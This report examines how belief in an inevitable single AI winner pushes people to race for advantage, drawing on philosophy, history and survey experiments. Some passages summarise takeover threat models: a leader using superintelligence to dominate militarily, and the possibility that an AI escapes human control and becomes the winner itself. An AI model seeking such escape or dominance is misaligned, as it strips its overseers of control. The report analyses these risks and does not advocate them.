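# How belief in an inevitable AI winner turns effort toward winning the race

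## What does it mean to believe that one AI winner is inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Many of the largest AI companies now treat AGI as a target for the next decade. Some people who expect them to reach it also hold a much stronger view, that advanced AI will arrive and produce a single dominant winner whatever anyone does to prevent it. This report calls that view "inevitability belief". It may lead people to work for their own side's victory rather than give up.

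### Three claims in one

The belief that one AI winner is inevitable combines three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that somebody will build advanced AI. The second is that a single actor will then have power over everyone else. The third is that nobody can prevent either outcome.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps. One large camp accepts arrival but rejects dominance. Its members expect AI to take over much or even nearly all of human work without ever giving one actor the means to prevail over all others. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), rejects futility. For much of its argument, it grants that controlling AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, but it still holds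 that states can cooperate to avoid a race.

Futility is also the claim people most often overstate. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a newcomer named Amy asked why people could not simply decide against building such systems. One commenter conceded that in theory they could, but called it "intractably hard" to get everyone to agree and then to keep the agreement in private. The commenter was judging how likely success is. Someone who puts the chance of stopping AI at five per cent has a reason to try something else first, but has not shown that trying to stop it is useless.

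Someone can accept all three claims without knowing who the winner will be, just as one can be sure that a tournament will produce a champion, and that nobody can cancel the final, without any idea of who will win. Believing that a winner is inevitable means believing that the contenders' chances of winning add up to one, but it doesn't determine each contender's chance. That the winner is already settled would be a fourth claim.

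The best-known advocates of competing leave open who will win. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of a widely read essay series on AGI, Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also insists that the United States "must win", which implies that it could lose. Amadori and colleagues found that people who expect the first builder to dominate generally do not confidently predict that their own alliance will prevail, and see competing as necessary to improve its odds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that at most one party could win such a race, and that the winner might be the AI itself if it escapes human control.

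### "Eventually" and "within n years"

The word "inevitable" is also ambiguous about time. Borretti (2026) observes in *On Inevitability* that it covers the entire future of humanity, and almost anything will happen over so long a period. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics, but that is no reason to hasten it. Borretti thinks much of the talk about AI contains this mistake, moving from "machines will surpass us some day" to "so we might as well build them now". Borretti suggests adding a time limit and calling an outcome "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. Somebody might hold that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, and each claim would be shown wrong if its deadline passed without the outcome.

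Claims of inevitability are also much stronger than ordinary forecasts. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have since moved much closer. But even a near median date leaves a 50 per cent chance that AI will reach that level later or never, and the forecast already includes the experts' guesses about what governments and companies will do.

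People can believe that superintelligence is inevitable in one of these senses but not the other. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for a bleak 2025 AI scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think that people can slow superintelligence down but cannot stave it off. They accept that it will arrive eventually but deny that it is, in Borretti's terms, 10-inevitable.

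Borretti argues against n-inevitability by pointing to how few people are involved. By the essay's count, there are in effect two companies at the frontier, both in one city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward. Only America and China are in the running. Borretti thinks inevitability would have been easier to argue in the early nuclear age, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb. This is a good argument that prevention is possible, because governments can find and regulate a small number of expensive projects, but a weaker argument that it is likely. The number may also grow, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers who trail the leader can catch up partly by training their systems on the leader's outputs.

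### Where the idea of a single winner comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not".

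The hypothesis covers more than an AI winner. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a single moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought one attraction of a singleton was that it could end dangerous arms races. He set no date for its arrival, and he wrote that if a singleton's costs and risks outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely to form.

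The link between AI and a singleton is a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for technological and other advantages large enough to permit "complete world domination". The usual argument that the first developer would get one starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better than people at designing machines. Once AI systems did most AI research, human researchers would no longer limit its pace. Better systems would then produce still better ones, a process called an intelligence explosion. A project that reached this stage with a small lead would pull away from its rivals and could then use its systems to develop military technology. Amadori and colleagues list what advocates expect from this, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate,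 vast drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. The leader could then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent.

A little mathematics shows how much depends on the shape of the growth. Let C be a project's capability, and suppose first that it grows in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = kC

This is ordinary exponential growth. If two projects follow this equation and one is six months behind, the distance between them grows, but the ratio of their capabilities never changes. A follower at half the leader's level stays at half. Suppose instead that each gain speeds up the next by more than its share:

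dC/dt = kC^(1+a), with a greater than zero

Now the ratio widens too, and in theory the leader's capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The follower is still only six months behind, but most of the explosion may happen in those six months. In such a world, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner put it in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. If growth were only exponential, the leader would need something more, such as a large head start or active interference with its rivals.

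Sceptics have questioned this step from the beginning. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace asked why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money, which also compounds, grows steadily. Replying to a separate point about scale, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and that governments would probably seize the assets of a firm that did grow dominant. He concluded that a decisive advantage depends on a very fast jump in capability that surprises most of the world. The arithmetic now favours the leaders more, since a project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredfold gain to reach the same output, but the point about seizure still holds.

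Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that AI systems of the present kind, which need long training runs, would take months or years to go from human level to strongly superhuman, so several projects might advance at once with none far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a project might need an enormous lead to dominate. If successive levels of AI capability were numbered, level 30 might be able to dominate level 15 but not level 29. A lead that wide is hard to keep when well-resourced states can steal a company's models, or sabotage its data centres once they see that it could become dominant. A single winner is still possible, but it depends on speed, secrecy and the behaviour of rivals, all of which are uncertain.

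The other source of the belief is an analogy with evolution. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of major transitions in the history of life. Their book, as quoted in *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, defines these as changes after which things that could once reproduce independently can do so only as part of a larger whole. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) gives the standard cases, in which genes assembled into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged into the complex cell, single cells gave rise to bodies, and some animals came to live in colonies that reproduce as units. The analogy extends this series into the future. Heylighen (2007), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, foresaw a "global superorganism" made up of humanity and its technology. Bostrom's note makes a similar argument from human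 history. It traces a progression from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, and extrapolates to a singleton.

The analogy is poor support for the idea of one AI winner because the biological transitions did not leave one survivor. Multicellular life arose several times independently, and *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms go on living beside more complex ones. Bacteria, for example, still thrive. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that people did not fuse into higher-level individuals as cells did, so human societies are a doubtful example of such a transition. The complex cell came from a merger in which both partners lived on inside the result, rather than from one rival subduing the other.

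People have drawn opposite forecasts from the same history. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take it to show that new intelligence will be plural and social, with humans closely involved. In a 2026 release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolving AI systems replace or dominate humans. But the warning begins "If we fail to act", and Szathmáry's co-authored paper recommends strict human control over how AI systems reproduce.

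### Inevitability as a story

Some critics think belief in an inevitable AI winner reflects the interests of those who promote it more than the technology. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI gives the industry's present course a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company does not build it, another will. The institute said this helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse for leaving them alone. Jedlička (2026) similarly argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of AI risk treat technology as the driver and underrate collective action, including the serious social conflict that the mere expectation of advanced AI might set off. Part of the institute's case is now weaker. It relied on the shallowness of the models of the day and on surveys of researchers who doubted that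 existing methods would lead to AGI, but by late 2026 Rendall and colleagues could describe AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. The institute's point about who benefits from the belief does not depend on those doubts. Showing who profits from a belief is a reason to examine the evidence for it, but does not show that the belief is false.

### Two responses to the belief

Redirection means moving effort from preventing or shaping an outcome to helping one's own side win. Suppose the shopkeepers in a small town become convinced that one big store will end up with all the trade. One of them has spent a year petitioning the council to keep big stores out. She drops the petition, borrows heavily and tries to turn her own shop into the big store.

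Disengagement means no longer working on the outcome. Her neighbour, who signed the same petition and came to the same conclusion, stops going to council meetings. In AI, disengagement might mean leaving a developer, a research field or political life. An engineer who quits an AI company to campaign for a ban has not disengaged, because they are still working on the outcome and presumably do not believe that trying to prevent it is futile.

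Both shopkeepers have given up on keeping the big store out. What separates them is that she thinks the store could still be hers.

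## Why would someone who believes this work harder instead of giving up?

The shopkeeper who borrows to build the big store has made a calculation that her neighbour could also have made. Neither of them can gain anything now by petitioning, but they may still gain a good deal by working to become the big store.

Even if prevention looks impossible, working to win is still worthwhile if the winner is undecided, it matters who wins, and one's own effort can change the odds. Someone who accepts all three conditions can put the effort they used to spend on prevention into winning.

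### When resignation follows instead

If any of the three conditions fails, giving up is reasonable. Suppose a national chain has already bought the only large site in town. The winner is then settled, and no amount of borrowing will change it. People who think one company or country is too far ahead in AI for anyone to catch see the AI race the same way. That belief can lead rivals to despair and the leading side to relax.

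Suppose instead that the site is still for sale, but the shopkeeper expects every big store, including her own, to treat the town the same way. She then has no reason to care who buys the site. In her 2023 TIME essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace suggests that for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, though researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. Fear can also make people indifferent, because someone who is certain that AI will escape human control whoever builds it has no reason to prefer one builder over another.

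The third condition fails if the shopkeeper has no savings and no bank will lend to her. Most people are in that position with AI. A nurse in Lisbon may believe that one country will dominate the rest, and care very much which one, but be unable to affect the outcome. So the reasoning predicts that mainly people with some leverage will redirect their effort, while many others who believe the same things will give up. *On Inevitability* describes executives and security officials who have that leverage. Both groups start from the premise that superintelligence is coming. The executives conclude that they must build it first and build it right, and the officials conclude that they must beat China to it.

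### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Someone who could help one of two sides gives each outcome a score: 100 if their own side wins, 40 if the rival wins, and 80 if nobody builds the technology. The two sides have even odds. If somebody does build it, the expected score is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

This is 10 less than the score for nobody building it, so this person would rather the race did not happen.

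If a year of work on winning raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, it is worth 0.01 × (100 − 40), or 0.6. If a year of work on prevention raises the chance that nobody builds the technology by q, it is worth q × (80 − 70), or 10q. Prevention is the better use of the year only if q exceeds 6 percentage points, which means campaigning would have to raise the chance of prevention more than six times as much as engineering raises the chance of winning. So a person can wish that nobody would build the technology, think prevention is possible, and still do better by competing.

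The calculation changes if the winner might lose control of the system. If that risk is 30 per cent and losing control scores 0, a win for one's own side is worth 70 on average and a win for the rival 28, so the expected score falls to 49. The year spent on winning is then worth 0.42 and the year spent on prevention 31q, so the threshold falls to about 1.4 points. For any risk r, the year spent on winning is worth 0.6 × (1 − r) and the year spent on prevention (10 + 70r) × q.

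| Risk that the winner loses control | A year spent on winning | A year spent on prevention | Prevention pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 10q | 6 points |
| 30% | 0.42 | 31q | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 0.06 | 73q | 0.08 points |

When the danger is great, even a slim hope of prevention is worth pursuing. At 90 per cent risk, raising the chance of prevention by one in a thousand is worth more than raising the chance of winning by one in a hundred. But someone who believes an AI winner is inevitable thinks a year's work raises the chance of prevention by exactly zero. If that increase, q, is zero, then a year spent on prevention, worth 73q, is worth nothing, while a year spent on winning is still worth 0.06. Short of certain ruin, no level of danger will move this person from winning to prevention. Greater danger can only lower the value of winning until they would rather disengage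 and spend the year on something else.

Believing that prevention is impossible therefore has very different practical effects from believing that it is very hard. *On Inevitability* also argues that setting a probability at 100 per cent distorts thinking, and that people who hold the belief strongly "won't even consider or notice" prevention as an option. The difference matters only for people who would prefer that nobody built the technology. An enthusiast who scored that outcome at 60 would already prefer the race, at least while the risk was low, and would compete whether or not anyone could stop it.

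Besides changing who wins or whether anyone does, effort may also change the risk. At the 30 per cent level, each percentage point of risk is worth 0.7, so making any winner one point safer is worth more than raising the odds of winning by one point, even to someone who thinks prevention is impossible. Many AI safety researchers seem to reason like this. *On Inevitability* describes them as in a "mad scramble" to have safety in place before superintelligence arrives. By the same arithmetic, effort that raises the odds of winning by one point but adds more than about 0.6 of a point of risk is worse than doing nothing. Unlike mathematical models of a race, the example also holds the rival's effort fixed.

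### The lazy argument

The neighbour who stopped going to council meetings was following what ancient philosophers called the lazy argument. Cicero's *de Fato* (44 BC, translated 1914) gives the example of a sick man. He is fated either to recover or not to recover, the argument goes, and calling a doctor won't change which, so the doctor is useless. Cicero observes that anyone who accepted this would do nothing all their life. He also points out that the argument doesn't need fate, since it works just as well if we assume that "he will recover" has been true from all eternity.

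Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed in fate, so he had to answer the argument that a man fated to recover will do so whether or not he calls a doctor. He distinguished simple facts from compound ones. Socrates' death on a certain day might be a simple fact, fixed whatever he does. Laius fathering Oedipus is compound, because it cannot happen unless Laius sleeps with his wife. Recovery may be compound too, in which case, as Cicero reports the reply, "it is as much fated that you shall consult a physician" as that you will get well. The argument's mistake is in the words "whether or not", because a forecast that a man will recover does not imply the causal claim that he would recover without a doctor.

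Carneades, a later philosopher of the sceptical Academy, made a different argument, against fate itself. He reasoned that if every event follows from earlier causes, all bound together, then nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. This does not challenge Chrysippus's point that doctors may be useful even if everything is fated.

The arrival of advanced AI looks like a compound event, since it cannot happen unless people raise the money, build the data centres and train the systems. Someone who moves from "it will come" to "it will come whatever we do" has made the sick man's mistake, unless they have a further reason to think that another builder will take over whenever one stops. A believer who tries to win the race reasons inconsistently, because they accept, as Chrysippus would, that their own victory depends on work but assume the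 technology will arrive regardless.

### Working for a result already decided

Chrysippus explains why a fatalist might take steps towards an outcome. The sociologist Max Weber described people who worked hard even though they believed their work could not affect the outcome they cared about most. They were the Calvinists of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), who were taught that God has decided from eternity whom to save and that nothing a person does can change the decision. Weber accepted that fatalism was the logical conclusion, but believers found it unbearable not to know whether God had chosen them. Their pastors told them they had a duty to believe he had, and recommended constant work in a worldly calling as a way to become confident of it, since such work was a sign of salvation even though it could not earn it.

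Two of the three conditions fail here, because the result is settled, though hidden, and effort cannot change it. Yet on Weber's account people worked harder than before. If he was right, the expected-value calculation is only one reason that belief in an inevitable outcome can make people work harder. They may also work to feel that they are among the winners. But Weber drew mostly on pastoral writing for this step of his argument, and such writing is better evidence of what ministers advised than of how their congregations behaved. Historians still dispute how much the doctrine contributed to capitalism.

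Plekhanov described energetic fatalists before Weber did, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898). He thought the Puritans were more energetic than any other party in seventeenth-century England, and he gave the early followers of Mohammed as another example. In some periods, he thought, fatalism had been psychologically necessary for vigorous action. He argued that people who see their own activity as a link in an inevitable chain waver less because they feel unable to act otherwise. This is plausible, but his examples are all people who became famous for what they did, and fatalists who did little left less of a record.

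### Why strive for an inevitable revolution?

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov had a practical reason to care about this question, because his movement held that socialism was inevitable and also asked people to make sacrifices for it. Critics found this absurd, since nobody would form a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Plekhanov answered that human action is among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse.

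Suppose an event I welcome will happen at time T, once a sum of circumstances, S, is in place, including my own work, a. You persuade me that the event is inevitable, so I stop working, and the sum falls to S − a. My idleness may alarm somebody else into doing an amount of work b in my place. The event still happens on time if b equals a, but if b is smaller, it happens later, less completely, or not at all. Whoever made the prediction also miscounted, because they didn't foresee that hearing it would make me stop working. Plekhanov says a sound prediction has to include its own effects, both on the people it makes idle and on those it inspires.

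In a 1988 essay, Shaw finds Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory but his discussion of how much individuals matter to history more insightful. The arithmetic requires only that human effort is among the causes of some outcomes, so it doesn't depend on a theory of free will. It works just as well for someone who thinks the future is a matter of probabilities.

Plekhanov had in mind people who wanted the revolution. He expected its opponents, once convinced that it was coming, either to slacken or to fight on with the energy of despair. He did not discuss opponents who might try to take it over, and his theory left them little room to do so, because the winning class was already determined. The belief that AI will have one winner leaves open who that will be, so people who would have preferred that nobody build the technology can try to become the winner.

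The philosopher G. A. Cohen took up the same puzzle in a 1986 paper, *Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism*, and again a decade later in *The Development of Socialism from Utopia to Science*, one of his Gifford Lectures. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Canada. At about twelve he met Tim Buck, the general secretary of the Canadian Communist Party, and was dazzled because he supposed that Buck knew when socialism would come. It did not occur to him that Buck might then just wait for it to happen. Cohen uses a comparison that Marx and Engels often made to explain why someone would work for an outcome they think is certain. A pregnant woman may be sure that her baby will come in a certain week and still want a midwife. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes a related remark from his book on Marx's theory of history, that the revolution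 is inevitable because of what rational people will do, not in spite of it.

An essay published by the Mises Institute, a libertarian research organisation, calls Marx's comparison of revolutionaries to midwives a feeble evasion. It argues that Marx thought the laws of history fix when events happen as well as what happens, so nobody can hurry them. But this applies the lazy argument, that effort is pointless if the outcome is fixed, to dates. If history does fix the date of a revolution, it may do so partly through what revolutionaries will do.

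Cohen's own criticism is more damaging. A midwife delivers the baby that is coming, and does not normally ask what kind she would like or compare ways of producing one. Cohen thought Marxists had treated politics the same way, trusting that the solution to capitalism's problems would develop within capitalism and that they would only have to deliver it. He called this optimism a "dangerous inheritance" and concluded that socialists would have to do some designing. The midwife comparison explains why people work for something they think is inevitable, but it also shows how they can stop asking whether it is good.

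### "If I don't, someone else will"

Any one of the thousands of people helping with a large undertaking can say that the others would manage without them. People use this thought to excuse not helping a good cause and to excuse joining a bad one. Jonathan Glover examined the second use in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if they refuse.

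The excuse that "someone else will" would also justify working as a hired killer or a torturer, since someone can always be found to do those jobs. Yet Glover thinks it is hard to refute, especially for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences. If taking the job makes no difference, it is hard for them to say what is wrong with it. He replies that "someone else will" shows only that someone will fill the post, not that taking it makes no difference.

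Glover then considers the other effects of refusing the job. A conscientious scientist who turns it down can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants, who may not care about usefulness, might have done nothing better. Accepting makes the work somewhat more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle does a little to discredit it, which rejected applicants who only complain about the job market will not do. Refusing also lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. These effects are small, and Glover admits that they are not always enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have no good consequentialist reason to turn the job down.

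The excuse also assumes that the substitute would do the same thing, equally well and at the same speed (in Plekhanov's terms, that b equals a). That is often false. The employer may take months to find someone, and the second choice may be less able. If the substitute comes from a similar job, that job is now empty, and somewhere along the chain of replacements there is one worker fewer. How much this matters depends on how scarce the skill is. According to *On Inevitability*, so few people can advance the frontier of AI that they keep moving between the same few companies. If so, the excuse is weak for them and much stronger for the many employees whose skills are common.

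Glover also imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job in order to do it badly, working as slowly as possible without getting sacked. A keen replacement would have got more done, so accepting the job seems better than refusing it. But Glover doubts that many people could keep this up. Constant deception in one part of life tends to spread to the others, and the scientist may come to despise themselves even if the reasoning was sound.

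Glover argues that when many people's acts add up to a harm, each act should be assigned its share, even if nobody could notice that share on its own. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any one villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. By the same reasoning, one person's effect on the pace of a large field counts even if it is small. If a thousand researchers together bring a dangerous technology forward by a year, each accounts for about nine hours.

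People who race usually rely on a different version of the excuse, which some founders of AI companies have used. As Grace puts it in TIME, the worry is that if "we" don't sprint, someone less responsible will. This version claims that the substitute would be worse, which gives people a reason to act, where the scientist had only an excuse. But it also assumes that the less careful rival would move just as fast without competition. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. The reasoning fails if Bob was going to walk, or if he runs only because he sees somebody else running.

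Glover uses the word "spirals" for cases in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. His examples are a run on a currency and a small party whose votes persuade other voters that it could win. Decisions to join a race can spread this way, and so can refusals. Glover says nobody can tell in advance where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. Someone who joins a race therefore can't assume that the number of competitors will stay the same.

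Glover also considers the danger of teaching people to think this way. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, warns that people would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior" with bad arguments that it made no difference. Someone in a race has an obvious motive to do so. The founder of a leading AI company needs to believe that the company can change who wins, or there would be no point in competing, and also that the technology would arrive just as soon without it. Both could be true, but a company capable enough to change who wins is probably also capable enough to make the technology arrive sooner.

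## What evidence is there that the belief makes people compete?

People often do not act on their beliefs, so a coherent argument for competing does not show that anyone competes because of it. To test that directly, a researcher would have to take people with the means to compete, persuade a randomly chosen half that one AI winner is coming whatever they do, and compare what the two halves did over the following year. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence consists of experiments on related beliefs, opinion polls about AI, and what AI developers have written about their own motives.

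### Liking what seems likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people like an outcome more when they think it is more likely. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California. Each person read one of five forecasts attributed to expert analysts. The forecasts ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

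Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate higher when the forecast favoured him, even if they opposed him, although the rise in Democrats' ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People without a party showed no such pattern. The psychologists then told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students minded a large rise less when it was more likely, and liked a large cut less when it was less likely. The odds did not affect how they felt about small changes. People seem to adjust their wishes to their expectations mainly when they have something at stake.

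For AI, this could make people compete more or less. Someone who becomes sure that AGI will arrive may start to like the idea, and would then have less reason to prevent it and more reason to help build it. But someone who becomes sure that a rival will win should start to mind that less. In the last section's worked example, a win for one's own side scored 100 and a win for the rival 40. If the 40 rises, the reason to compete shrinks. Kay and colleagues' results therefore suggest that people will come to accept whatever they think is settled. If they think only the arrival of AGI is settled, they may still compete over who gets it.

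However, the experiment measured ratings, not behaviour. A Democrat who minded a Bush presidency slightly less could still have voted for Gore.

### Certain and nearly certain

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, studied when people accept a restriction on their freedom and when they resist it. Seventy-six undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

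Students who thought the law was certain favoured lower limits more than students who read only about safety did, and those who thought it was only probable favoured them less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

In a second experiment, 258 American adults were asked about using a phone while driving. Compared with people who read about no ban, those who thought a ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who thought officials might still vote the ban down said it mattered more, even when the chance of that was "quite small". Neither effect appeared when people read that the ban was in India. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explained that there is no point in fighting a restriction one can do nothing about, but if there is a chance of beating it, it makes sense to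 want the restricted thing even more.

The worked example gave a reason to treat "impossible to prevent" very differently from "very hard to prevent", and these people did treat them differently. If the result carries over to AI, someone who sees a five per cent chance of prevention would resent AI and fight it, and only someone who sees no chance would come to accept it.

Small experiments about driving are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The first had about 25 students in each group, and one of its two main effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Things other than certainty can also produce acceptance. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to think about it. Expecting a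 change may also matter less than living with it. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin's later report of three field studies, people rationalised changes such as San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles more once the changes took effect.

The larger problem is that nobody in these experiments could compete. A driver who dislikes a speed limit, for example, cannot compete for the power to set it. The experiments show how people stop resisting, which is the first half of redirection, but not whether they would then try to win.

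Research on climate change has the same limit. Mayer and Smith, in *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019), compared survey answers across countries and found that people who thought climate change could not be stopped were less willing to change their behaviour or pay for action against it. This is a correlation, and some people may adopt the belief because it excuses them from paying. Climate fatalists can also give up but have nothing to compete for, because there is no prize for causing climate change first.

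### Most people expect AGI and want to slow it down

Most Americans expect advanced AI, but most also want it developed slowly, which suggests that expecting it is not enough to make people want a race. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from the autumn of 2025. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, published it. Three quarters of respondents thought that companies would develop "expert-level AI", meaning systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and two thirds expected superhuman AI. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could show that the systems were safe.

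The comparison between groups is more informative than the totals. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI could already do and asked them to rate their own knowledge.

| Group | Expect expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75% | 67% |
| High score on the knowledge test | 86% | 77% |
| Low score on the knowledge test | 59% | 54% |
| Call their own knowledge advanced or expert | 71% | 59% |

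People who scored high on the test were the most certain that advanced AI was coming, and they were more likely than low scorers to want strong regulation. Self-described experts were slightly less certain than the average adult, but 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development. Support was highest among people who work in AI or machine learning, at 52 per cent. So in this survey, the people most certain that AI was coming were not the most likely to support unrestricted development.

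This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which expecting AI is enough to make people favour building it. It is weaker evidence against the claim about belief in inevitability, because the survey question was whether companies would develop advanced AI, not whether anyone could stop them or whether one actor would win. Many of the people who expected AI supported a pause, so they must have thought one was possible. The figures for AI workers come from a small part of the sample, and those workers supported heavily regulated development even more than unrestricted development, so some of them evidently supported both.

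### Does mentioning a race change people's minds?

Polls that mention China come closer to measuring the belief because they add a rival who might win. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 Americans rated, from 0 to 10, how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. Of these, 72 per cent gave it at least a 6, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) survey, which offered worded answers instead of numbers, 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, while 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important. Pew's lower figures may come from the difference in scales, so they do not show that people lost interest over the year.

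People can want to be ahead in AI without wanting to give up safety for it, and when pollsters make them choose, most choose caution. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

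Measured support for AI oversight depends partly on how the question is worded. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The 78 per cent came from a question whose other option few people would find attractive: no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. But even with the least favourable wording, only 23 per cent opposed oversight. Support for caution is not peculiar to America. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment in seven countries in which people judged policies that varied in several features at once. They generally put safety before innovation and preferred international to national approaches.

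*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an American survey experiment published in 2019, comes closest to testing race framing itself. The researchers told every respondent that leading analysts thought an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some respondents then read a short article that urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, or gave the same warning with an appeal to common humanity.

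The article urging investment hardly changed anyone's views. The plain warning about war caused a 27 per cent drop in agreement that America should spend more on military AI. Most people weakly agreed both with spending more on military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

Everyone in the experiment had read a sentence saying that a race was beginning, so we can't tell how they would have answered without it. That sentence may already have had whatever effect a race message can have. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so many respondents probably had only a faint idea of what they were being asked to race towards.

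An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, found that support for restrictions could soften when people heard that China might become the world leader in AI. Initially, 66 per cent wanted policies that limit rapid development and 19 per cent wanted policies that allow it. Rapid development remained a minority view even after China was mentioned.

Talk of a rival may push some people towards competing, but not most of the public. This fits the reasoning about leverage, since voters who cannot build AI themselves have little reason to redirect their effort. Senators have more leverage. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, an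 image Senator Cory Booker had also used. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed calls for a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush.

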